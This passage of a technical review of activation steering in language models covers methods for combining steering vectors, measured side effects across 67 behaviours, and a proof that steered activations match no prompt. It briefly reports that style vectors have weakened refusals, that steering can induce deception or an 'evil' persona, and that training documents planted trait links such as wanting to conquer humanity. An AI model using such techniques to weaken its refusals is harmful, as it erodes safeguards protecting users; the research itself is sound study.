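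| Tones combined | K-Steering | Averaged vectors | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Much of the apparent rapid decline in both methods' effect as tones are added comes from how the effect is measured. The classifier's probabilities for the six tones sum to 1, so three wanted tones can average at most a third each, a rise of 0.17 from the unsteered average of a sixth. K-Steering achieved between 40 and 47 per cent of the possible rise whatever the number of tones. Averaged vectors achieved 37 per cent with two tones and 14 per cent with three.

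These figures may overstate K-Steering's success, because the classifier that measures it has the same design as the one that guides the steering. As a check, a language model judged the texts for the 15 combinations on which the two methods differed most, and favoured K-Steering in 10 of them. K-Steering's advantage is least certain with three attributes, where the judge favoured the averaged vectors in three cases out of five.

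It also disappeared when Oozeer and colleagues steered at every layer, towards one debating style and away from another. Across six pairs of styles, each method did better on two, and they tied on the other two. K-Steering did less harm on a small knowledge test of 171 questions. Averaged vectors for two tones lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 57.3 to 52.8 per cent, while with K-Steering it stayed at 57.3 per cent for any number of tones. The unchanged accuracy could mean that K-Steering was harmless, or that it barely changed these short answers. In the debating tests, large steps made the text incoherent, which reduced the score to zero.

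### Setting an attribute to a chosen level

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, even if the activation already represents the attribute strongly. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues instead move each activation to a chosen position in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026). They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B Chat and steered two attributes at a time, or three in one comparison.

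They first put all strengths on a common scale. For each vector, they find the range of strengths over which the trait's score climbs steadily, and call its ends −1 and +1. For the power-seeking vector, the score flattened out below a strength of about −0.6 and peaked at about 0.5, so those strengths became −1 and +1.

The next step replaces adding with setting. Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and let ā and b̄ be the average activations with and without the trait. For a chosen level α, the method computes a target t and moves the activation x along u until it is level with the target:

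t = ((1 + α)/2)ā + ((1 − α)/2)b̄

x' = x + (u·(t − x))u

In the wedding example from the first section, the averages were (5, 6) and (2, 2), which makes u = (0.6, 0.8). For α = 1, the target is (5, 6), and its position along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8. The activation (10, 0) is at position 6, so the method moves it 1.8 along u, to (11.08, 1.44). It would not move an activation already at 7.8.

When two steering vectors overlap, the order matters, because setting the second trait also moves the activation along the first vector and partly undoes the first setting. Ogasawara and colleagues solve this by writing the activation as a weighted sum of the two vectors and using the weights as its coordinates. For example, let u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, and let the activation be (5, 4). This equals 2u₁ + 5u₂, so its new coordinates are 2 and 5. To set the first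 trait to 6 and leave the second alone, the method computes 6u₁ + 5u₂ = (9, 4). Each coordinate can change without affecting the other, so the order no longer matters.

For real activations, the experimenter collects the steering vectors as the columns of a matrix U. The coordinates z and the steered activation are then

z = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀx

x' = x + U(z' − z)

where z' contains the chosen values. Any part of the activation that the steering vectors can't build stays as it was.

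Ogasawara and colleagues call this orthogonalising, but the vectors become orthogonal only in the new coordinates. In the example, the activation still moved along u₁, and its position along u₂ rose from 6.2 to 8.6. Later layers receive the activation (9, 4), not the new coordinates, so only an experiment can show whether the second behaviour stays unchanged.

The evaluation used multiple-choice questions and scored each trait by how strongly the model favored the matching answer. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of that score as the other trait's strength varies, so lower is better. Range is the change in the score between levels −1 and +1, so higher is better. The figures below are averages over five pairs of traits with cosine similarities from 0.62 to 0.87.

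| Method | Sensitivity | Range, other trait at −1 | Range, other trait at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set last | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting, orthogonalised | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement came from setting the traits instead of adding vectors. Orthogonalising made the result independent of the order in which the traits were set and slightly increased the range. It also raised sensitivity for the trait set last, so its main benefit was treating both traits equally.

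In a comparison with three traits, setting scored lower on each when orthogonalised. Ogasawara and colleagues used Nguyen and colleagues' tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Without steering, the model chose the desired answer in 63.0, 89.0 and 59.5 per cent of cases respectively. Adding difference-of-means vectors without rescaling the strengths reduced these figures to 43.5, 47.0 and 48.0. Setting gave 84.0, 96.0 and 72.0, and its orthogonalised version gave 78.5, 95.0 and 69.5. The results don't show whether MAT-Steer or Ogasawara and colleagues' method is better overall, because the unsteered scores differ too much. On toxicity, Nguyen and colleagues started from 48.1 per cent, and Ogasawara and colleagues could not reproduce their data split.

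Some combinations may be hard for any of these methods. Ogasawara and colleagues wanted a psychotherapy chatbot to be warm but not sycophantic. The unsteered model scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. When they added vectors to reduce sycophancy and increase warmth, sycophancy fell to 51.5, but warmth also fell, to 30.0. The orthogonalised method kept warmth at 43.0 with the same sycophancy, which is better but still below the unsteered model's warmth. The researchers suspect the cause is the training examples, almost none of which were warm without also being sycophantic.

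### Plain addition with a layer for each attribute

All these remedies make steering more complicated. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) returned to plain addition because they suspected that its failures came from poorly chosen layers and strengths. Earlier results were mixed. According to their paper, adding vectors at different layers had worked for two writing instructions in a small test, and Dynamic Activation Composition had combined language, safety and formality by steering attention heads throughout one model.

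Kang and colleagues steered four instruction-tuned models with 8 to 70 billion parameters toward two or three attributes at once. One pair was language and conciseness. They computed language vectors from 260 sentences in English and 260 in each of nine other languages, and a conciseness vector from 540 prompts with and without an instruction such as "Be concise". They tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. The language vectors worked best at an early layer and the conciseness vector nearer the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6.

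They then asked 70 ordinary questions in English and scored the answers from 0 to 1 on three points: how many were in the target language, how relevant and coherent they were, and how much shorter they were than unsteered answers. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, as on AxBench.

For this pair, steering generally scored below a prompt that asked for the same two things, and results varied considerably between languages. Llama-3.1-8B did worst and Qwen2.5-14B best. Kang and colleagues list as a success a German answer to a question about how vaccination works and what herd immunity is. Their translation reads, "Vaccines protect against infections: – No infection: No illness, no pain." The answer is short and in German, but it doesn't mention herd immunity, and the original contains two grammatical errors.

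Kang and colleagues conclude that plain addition works reliably if each attribute has a suitable layer and strength, but their evidence comes mainly from combinations other than language and conciseness. That pair supports a weaker claim, that the two vectors can act together but a prompt usually works better. Better tuning might narrow the gap, since Kang and colleagues kept the strengths that had worked best for each vector alone. The arithmetic above suggests that two vectors together may need lower strengths than either one separately.

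Kang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to overlap between their steering vectors. The cosine similarities were close to zero at most layers, but became slightly positive between the language and conciseness vectors in late layers. Overlap is a doubtful explanation because they added both vectors well before those layers. The overlap was also larger for languages that need more tokens to express the same text, so it may partly reflect text length. It could still matter if the late layers process both attributes along a shared direction, but the experiment didn't test that.

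### Whether orthogonal vectors give independent behaviours

Kang and colleagues conjecture that the cosine between two vectors predicts how well they combine. Orthogonal vectors neither reinforce nor cancel each other at the layer where they are added. After that layer, though, the activation passes through many non-linear steps, and two orthogonal changes can still affect the same behaviour.

Ogasawara and colleagues' vectors for wealth seeking and myopia, for example, had a cosine of only 0.028. When they added both vectors, the wealth-seeking score still varied with a standard deviation of 0.57 as the myopia strength changed. The score's whole range between −1 and +1 was 1.93 or 1.20, depending on the myopia setting. They varied the strengths up to twice the useful range, so some of this variation may come from general damage to the model rather than a link between the two traits. But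 setting the traits reduced the standard deviation to 0.23, and orthogonalising hardly changed it further. The vectors overlapped so little that most of this reduction must have come from something other than removing the overlap.

Conversely, vectors can overlap without much effect on behaviour. In *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality steering, the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.601. Raising the nervousness strength from 0 to 2 increased the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. If the side effect were proportional to the correlation, and carelessness responded as readily as nervousness, the carelessness score would have risen by about 50 points. Still, 15 points is a considerable change in a trait that nobody meant to steer.

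In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) took directions for the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and neuroticism, from a Llama and a Mistral model of about 8 billion parameters. They compared these unconstrained directions with versions they had made partly or fully orthogonal. They found that the original directions depended on each other and concluded that this limits fully independent control of the traits. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this work as showing that geometric independence doesn't guarantee independent effects on behaviour.

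If later processing causes some of the interference, it may help to compute each vector under the conditions in which the model will use it. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a method that computes the first trait's vector in the usual way, then trains each later vector on activations already steered with the earlier ones. Without this step, the success rate for several traits together dropped significantly. The full method also achieved higher personality scores than ordinary steering at any given perplexity, though perplexity is a poor guide to writing quality.

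A combination can also fail when the vectors don't interfere with each other. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examined 53 traits in two models, singly and in pairs. Some traits were natural defaults, which the model already displayed and steering could hardly increase. In one model, steering raised the score for hyperbole by 42.3 points on average but changed the score for respectfulness by −1.6. The outcome for a pair depended on whether its traits were natural defaults or easy to steer. If an experimenter combines hyperbole with respectfulness and respectfulness doesn't rise, the hyperbole vector may not be the cause. Only testing each vector alone can show whether the vectors interfere or respectfulness is hard to increase in the first place.

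### Directions extracted for joint targets

All the methods so far rely on the assumption that a combination consists of its separate attributes. But the writing of a person who is both imaginative and logical may not be simply the sum of imaginative and logical writing. Zai and colleagues tested the assumption by extracting a direction for the combination itself and comparing it with the directions for its parts.

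Zai and colleagues used eight "cognitive functions" from Jung's theory of personality, such as extroverted intuition, which generates possibilities, and introverted thinking, which checks them for logic. The theory is controversial among psychologists, and they use it only as a convenient set of labels. They had a language model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters. Each model under study then played the characters and filled in a questionnaire that scored all eight functions.

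For a single function, they took the ten characters with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest, and computed a difference of means from the model's activations as it answered questions in those roles. For a joint target, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and repeated the procedure. They extracted directions for twelve such pairs in three models. For each pair, they then looked for the weights w₁ and w₂ that brought the single directions u₁ and u₂ closest to the joint direction u₁₂, which they had scaled to length 1:

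r = u₁₂ − w₁u₁ − w₂u₂

The length of the residual r measures how much the single directions miss. It would be 0 for a perfect match and almost 1 for a random direction.

| Model | Own two functions | Unrelated functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The remaining parts, which Zai and colleagues call substantial, are smaller than their lengths suggest. A residual of length 0.38 accounts for 0.38² ≈ 0.14 of the joint direction's squared length, so the two single directions account for about 86 per cent. In Llama, the residual varied widely between pairs, from 0.24 for introverted intuition with extroverted thinking to 0.65 for introverted sensing with extroverted intuition. Gemma's low figures may be weak evidence about how traits combine, since even unrelated functions fitted fairly well in that model.

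Some of the residual is probably noise, because each direction comes from only twenty characters and a joint target selects different characters than a single-trait target does. The directions would therefore differ somewhat even if the traits combined perfectly. Extracting the same direction twice from separate groups of characters would show the size of this effect.

Zai and colleagues tested how one joint direction, for introverted thinking with extroverted intuition, affected the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it changed both questionnaire scores. But these scores came from the steered model's answers about itself, and a reader might not notice a difference in its writing. The researchers also did not try steering with the weighted sum of the two single directions. If the sum worked equally well, a separate joint direction would be unnecessary.

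## Unintended changes in other behaviours

A single steering vector can change behaviours that the experimenter meant to leave alone. Vectors for harmless behaviours, such as a particular output style, have weakened models' refusals of harmful requests. When an experimenter steers several behaviours at once, one vector can also change the behaviours that the other vectors are meant to control.

### Steering each of 67 behaviours

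Most steering studies check a few hand-picked behaviours for side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) instead lists 67 behaviours and measures how steering each one affects all the others. The list covers general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. It includes empathy, strictness in refusing, and initiative, which means making suggestions the user didn't ask for. The paper repeats the experiment in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

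For each behaviour, they computed a steering vector as a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts, one encouraging the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They added the vector at one middle layer, at every token of the prompt and the answer. The steered model then answered 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets, ranging from vague requests such as "Book me a flight" to borderline questions about how hackers break into accounts. The sets had to be varied because each prompt can reveal only some side effects. A request for a story, for instance, won't show whether the model has become worse at explaining code.

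Ong and colleagues also wanted to exclude side effects that were merely signs of broken text. For each vector, they looked for the widest range of strengths, negative and positive, at which perplexity rose by no more than 20 per cent and the text didn't become too repetitive. They generated four answers per prompt at each of five strengths in that range, about 128,000 per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

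To get one entry of the matrix, they fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt, averaged the slopes over the prompts, and multiplied by the width of the range:

Δᵢⱼ = wᵢMᵢⱼ

Here Mᵢⱼ is the average slope of behaviour j's score as the steering strength for behaviour i increases, and wᵢ is the width of the range of strengths for vector i. Suppose the range for initiative runs from −0.02 to 0.02, and the score for giving examples climbs steadily from 2.0 to 2.8 across it. The slope is 20 points per unit of strength and the width is 0.04, so the entry is their product, 0.8. The entry covers the whole range, so going from no steering to the highest strength changes the score by only about 0.4.

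The table shows how common the side effects were, counting only those that remained statistically significant after correcting for the thousands of comparisons.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that reliably changed their own behaviour | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Average number of side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Share of tested pairs with a side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
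| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of side effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Side effects are typically small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range. That is little more than 0.1 from the unsteered model, which a reader might not notice. Some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for explaining policies raised initiative by 1.09 points, and the vector for minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. In a small check, random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects depend on the particular vector.

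The closest comparison between side effects and intended effects comes from how Ong and colleagues chose their prompts. They used prompts for which, in a trial run, steering a behaviour changed that behaviour's score at least 1.5 times as much as any other score. Intended effects were therefore larger than side effects, but the prompts were selected for that difference, and a side effect could still be two-thirds as large as the intended one.

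Initiative was among the most disruptive behaviours to steer. In Gemma-3-4B, steering it affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only 9. The most disruptive vectors differed between models, however. The behaviour affected alone explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in the size of side effects, while the behaviour steered alone explained 5 to 15 per cent. Initiative and giving examples seem especially easy to disturb, since they account for six of the nine largest side effects that Ong and colleagues list for Gemma-3-4B.

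One pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix. Vectors that made answers more elaborate also tended to raise initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and to lower punchiness and minimal answers. Answer length alone explained at most 19 per cent of the side effects. The judge's definitions don't seem to have created the pattern either, because the strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered answers accounted for only about a tenth of their variation. Still, about half of the individual side effects came mostly from something other than elaboration. In the two Gemma models, so did most of the effect on core safety behaviours, so an experimenter who checks only answer length could miss a change in safety.

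These results depend heavily on the judge. A second judge from another model family ranked the answers almost identically (correlation 0.93), but a human check gave weaker support. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours, and only four behaviours reached the level of agreement with the judge that the researchers had set in advance. The matrix is therefore better evidence of what language models detect in the answers than of what readers would notice.

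### Predicting side effects from the similarity of vectors

Two steering vectors often affect each other's behaviours differently. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each vector affected the other's behaviour, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs like this. Experimenters often use the cosine between two vectors to predict whether one will affect the other's behaviour, but the cosine, like any measure that gives one number per pair, must get one of the two signs wrong when the effects are opposite.

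Ong and colleagues used the cosine to predict side effects for behaviours left out of the fitting. It explained 6 per cent of the variation in Gemma-3-4B, 1 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and 19 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. The best of five variants reached 23 per cent, but the best variant differed between models, so an experimenter would have to measure the side effects first to know which one to use. A low cosine with the refusal vector also didn't show that a vector would leave refusals unchanged, because the correlation between that cosine and the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative in all three models.

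### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' own method tries to follow the vector through the model. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model and recorded activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five further on. From these they fitted a matrix W, which predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They also trained a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

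M̂ᵢⱼ = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0) and the probe for empathy is (−1, 2). Applied directly to the vector, the probe gives −1, which predicts less empathy. If W maps the vector forward to (0.8, 0.5), the probe gives −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, which predicts slightly more. The predicted effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B can also differ from that of steering B on A, because each prediction uses the steering vector for the steered behaviour and the probe for the other.

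The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects when the steered behaviour was new to the method. It covers the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise well.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine, adjusted for how activations normally vary | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
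| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the side effects of the most similar measured behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The map helped in every model, but the forecasts stayed far below the limit. On all 67 behaviours, the correlations fell to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27. The method also uses some steering data, since Ong and colleagues chose the map's regularisation strength using the measured side effects of other behaviours. With a fixed regularisation strength, the figures in the table's fourth row drop to 0.27 and 0.33 for the Gemma models and stay at 0.35 for Qwen. Most of the remaining error came from the probes. Replacing the mapped vector with the change that steering caused at the later layer clearly improved the correlation only in Gemma-3-12B.

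For a practical warning, the direction of a side effect may matter more than its rank. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right in 68, 78 and 71 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. The plain cosine was right in 66, 75 and 67 per cent of cases, and its difference from the forecast was too small to distinguish from zero. The map and probes therefore have no demonstrated accuracy advantage over the cosine on this test, but they can cover behaviours that have no working steering vector.

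That tenth of pairs included only 18 to 23 per cent of the largest measured side effects. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually change was better than the forecast at finding large effects. Of the five behaviours the ranking flagged for each vector, 42 to 54 per cent were among the most affected, compared with 25 to 34 per cent of those the forecast flagged. An experimenter with such a ranking could use it to decide which behaviours to check, and use the forecast to estimate the likely direction of change. However, building the ranking requires steering many behaviours first.

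### Behaviours linked by training

Ong and colleagues studied links that already existed in their models, whereas Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created new ones, which let them compare the same model with and without each link. They used a language model to write 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two unrelated traits, mixed these with ordinary web text, and trained Qwen3.5-9B on the mixture. One character, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. Another is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. A third explains science like a friendly rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

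After this training, the model didn't show the second trait when asked relevant questions. Hahm and colleagues then computed a difference-of-means vector for the first trait, added it to the activations, and asked the model about the second trait. For Acaciawl, they steered towards owls and asked about the model's favourite tree.

| Steered behaviour | Other behaviour measured | Highest rate | Highest rate after removing the overlap |
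|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

To test whether the two steering vectors simply pointed in similar directions, Hahm and colleagues computed a vector for the second behaviour and removed its direction from the first vector (last column). The remaining vector still produced the intended behaviour in every answer at the best setting. It also still produced the unintended behaviour.

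Each rate is the highest found in a search over 32 layers and a range of strengths, with only ten answers per setting. One answer changes a rate by 10 percentage points, so the differences between the last two columns mean little. At many settings the second behaviour didn't appear at all. But when Hahm and colleagues steered the original model, which had not been trained on the documents, the second behaviour never appeared at any layer or strength. Chance can't easily explain this contrast, which indicates that the link came from the training documents.

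The experiment doesn't show how the link works. Later layers may connect owls with the rest of the character, or the owl vector may contain a direction for Acaciawl as a whole that the acacia vector doesn't capture. In either case, removing one direction wouldn't be enough. It is also unclear how often ordinary training creates links this strong, since few texts describe a pair of traits as insistently as these documents did.

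Links can also form through an intermediate behaviour. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. They then fine-tuned the model only to explain science like a rubber duck, and it recommended whisky in 64 per cent of the relevant answers, although no document had paired the duck style with whisky. They tested this only with fine-tuning, not with steering. If steering has the same effect, searching the training data for texts that mention both behaviours won't reveal every link.

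### Weak and reversed responses

Some behaviours hardly respond to their own vector. Ong and colleagues tested whether each vector moved its own behaviour in the right direction on at least one set of prompts without moving it significantly in the wrong direction on any. Of the 67 behaviours, 15 failed this test in each Gemma model and 20 failed in Qwen.

The effects of steering may depend on the kind of behaviour targeted. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 0 to 100. They compared steering with a prompt that told the same model which role to play.

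| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Recognisable types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's general tendencies but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. That is plausible for public figures, who did worst throughout. The ranking of the other categories is less certain, because in the researchers' sweep over steering strengths, recognisable types peaked higher than personality traits, the reverse of their order in the table. Steering also reduced average coherence to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, so some low scores may reflect oversteering. Bas and Novak also steered every target at layer 15, so a target that responded weakly there might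 respond better at another layer.

Even when a vector works on average, it can have the opposite effect on some inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined this in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-option questions. Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Braun measured the gap

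m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

If the myopia vector raises m from 1.0 to 1.8 on one question, steering has worked on that question. If m falls to 0.4, steering has had the opposite effect, even though the model still prefers the same answer.

The gap moved in the wrong direction for about a third of all questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets. A vector with no consistent effect would produce about 50 per cent, so the worst datasets are evidence of weak steering more than of a reliable reversal. The count also includes tiny shifts, so it doesn't mean that a third of the answers changed.

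Braun found two properties of the training activations that predicted how well steering would work. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for the individual questions pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the activations with and without the behaviour formed separate clusters along the vector. Braun measured this separation by

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

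where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two clusters along the vector, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both variances are 0.25, d′ is 4 and the clusters barely overlap. If both variances are 4, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

Bas and Novak, by contrast, found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the separation of a vector's training examples and the resulting trait score. The two findings may be compatible because the studies used different measures. Braun divided the gap between the averages by the spread of the activations and measured the change caused by steering, whereas Bas and Novak used the gap alone and measured the final score.

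Braun's explanation is that some behaviours don't correspond to any single direction, so any fixed vector would approximate them poorly. Braun tried seven formats for the training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but with each one, between 29 and 43 per cent of the questions still moved in the wrong direction. This suggests that the wording of the prompts wasn't the main cause, but all the evidence comes from one older model choosing between two answers.

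### Side effects when vectors are combined

Ong and colleagues steered one behaviour at a time, so their matrix is only indirect evidence of what happens when several are steered at once. A reasonable first guess is that the side effects add up. Within the ranges they tested, scores changed almost in proportion to the strength of a single vector, but this doesn't guarantee that the effects of two vectors can simply be added.

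Suppose an experimenter wants Gemma-3-4B to give short answers that still include useful, unrequested suggestions, and adds the vectors for minimal answers and initiative at their highest strengths. According to the matrix, the minimal-answer vector alone lowers initiative by about 0.45 points from its unsteered level, which works against the initiative vector. The two vectors' effects on the use of examples are about equal and opposite, so they should roughly cancel. Other side effects may accumulate. If each of five vectors makes answers slightly more elaborate, the combined answer could be far more elaborate than any one vector would make it.

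An experimenter who has measured the side effects could adjust the strengths to compensate. Imagine that one unit of the thoroughness vector raises thoroughness by 1 and disclosure of uncertainty by 0.3, while one unit of the disclosure vector raises disclosure by 1 and lowers thoroughness by 0.2. To raise both scores by 1, the strengths x and y must satisfy

x − 0.2y = 1

0.3x + y = 1

which gives x ≈ 1.13 and y ≈ 0.66. Unlike making the vectors orthogonal, this calculation uses the effects on behaviour, so it could in principle correct for links like those that Hahm and colleagues planted. It needs measured effects, because Ong and colleagues' forecasts predict the order and direction of side effects but not their size.

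No choice of strengths fixes the inputs that shift in the opposite direction to the one intended. If each of three vectors moves two-thirds of inputs in the right direction, and their failures are independent, all three work on only (2/3)³ ≈ 30 per cent of inputs. The share would be higher if the vectors tended to fail on the same inputs. All three average scores can improve even when most answers miss at least one target, so a test of combined steering should also count the answers that meet every target.

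## Whether any prompt could produce a steered activation

Prompts and steering both change a model's activations, but Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the activation that steering produces, so steering is not a shortcut to a state that the model could also reach by reading text. In mathematics, a function is surjective if its outputs cover every point of the target space. The function from prompts to activations is not surjective because its outputs don't include the steered activations.

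### Why an exact match has probability zero

Prompts are countable, because each one is a finite sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens. Each prompt gives one activation at a chosen layer and token, so the activations that prompts can produce are also countable, while the activation space is continuous. Adding a randomly chosen vector to one of these activations therefore has zero probability of producing exactly another.

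Experimenters don't choose steering vectors at random, though. They compute them from the same model's activations, so a match could in principle be built in. The proof deals with this by treating the weights Θ as the random quantity. For one steered prompt and one candidate prompt, it defines

g(Θ) = |r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))|²

where r is the natural activation of the steered prompt, r′ is that of the candidate, and v is the difference-of-means vector, here including the steering strength. All three depend on the weights, and g is zero only if the candidate matches the steered activation exactly.

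A transformer consists of operations such as sums, products and exponentials, which make g a real-analytic function, meaning that near every point it equals its power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. One nonzero value is enough to rule out the first case, so Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g is not zero, for example by setting almost all of them to zero so that an activation encodes only its token or its position. These weights needn't make a useful model.

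Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in a set with zero volume. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that gradient descent doesn't push the weights into such a set either, and used this to prove that two different prompts almost surely never share an activation at their last token. The final step covers all pairs of prompts at once, because there are only countably many pairs and countably many events of probability zero have a total probability of zero.

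For example, a model might have a single weight w, with prompt A giving the activation w, prompt B giving w² and prompt C giving 3w. The steering vector from A to B is then w² − w. Adding it to C gives w² + 2w, which equals the activation of A, B or C only if w is −1, 0 or 1. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of those values. But adding the vector to A gives w², the activation of B, whatever the weight is. The theorem excludes this case by requiring at least two texts on each side of the contrast. The case would arise with Turner and colleagues' single pair, because adding "Love" minus "Hate" to the activations for "Hate" at a strength of 1 would give those for "Love".

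Mishra and colleagues also consider a vector chosen to match another prompt at one token. They prove that if the experimenter keeps adding the same vector, the match almost surely fails at the next token, so a prompt almost surely can't reproduce what a fixed vector does. *Steer Like the LLM* points out that the effect of any steering prompt can, however, be written as an intervention on activations that varies from token to token, although this intervention depends in a complicated way on both prompts and on the answer so far.

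### The assumptions

The proof requires that the texts in the contrast vary in length and that no token position hold the same token in every text on one side. Mishra and colleagues consider these conditions realistic, but chat models begin every prompt with the same markers, which breaks the second condition as written. The proof can probably be repaired, because that condition is meant to exclude lopsided contrasts, such as one in which every text with the concept ends in one token and every text without it ends in another.

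Other assumptions concern training and arithmetic. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, lists what the idealised picture of training leaves out, including clipping of weights or gradients and low-precision updates. Computers also round numbers, which makes an exact match between a steered and a natural activation possible. If a steering vector is small enough, rounding removes it and leaves the natural activation unchanged.

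For natural activations, rounding seems to matter little at ordinary precision. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer they tested. Von Strauss found no matches in full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits. Neither experiment involved steering. The results make the idealised theory credible for real models, but its probability of one refers to the random starting weights, so it isn't a proof about any particular trained model.

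### Recovering prompts from activations

Mishra and colleagues tested the theorem with SipIt, an algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues developed to reconstruct a prompt from its activations. The activation at one position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so SipIt can work from left to right. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the unknown prompt is "ab". SipIt runs the model on each of the three tokens and finds that "a" gives the observed first activation. It then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac" and finds that "ab" gives the second. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including some made of random tokens.

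Mishra and colleagues ran the steering test on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They steered each model with a vector for refusal and a vector for an "evil" persona, using ten prompts per vector. SipIt recovered the prompts from the natural activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time on the steered activations.

That failure is weak evidence by itself. The first position has only as many natural activations as the vocabulary has tokens, and adding a vector large enough to change the answer was unlikely to produce one of them. SipIt also compares position by position, so it tests only prompts of the original length, whereas the theorem covers prompts of any length.

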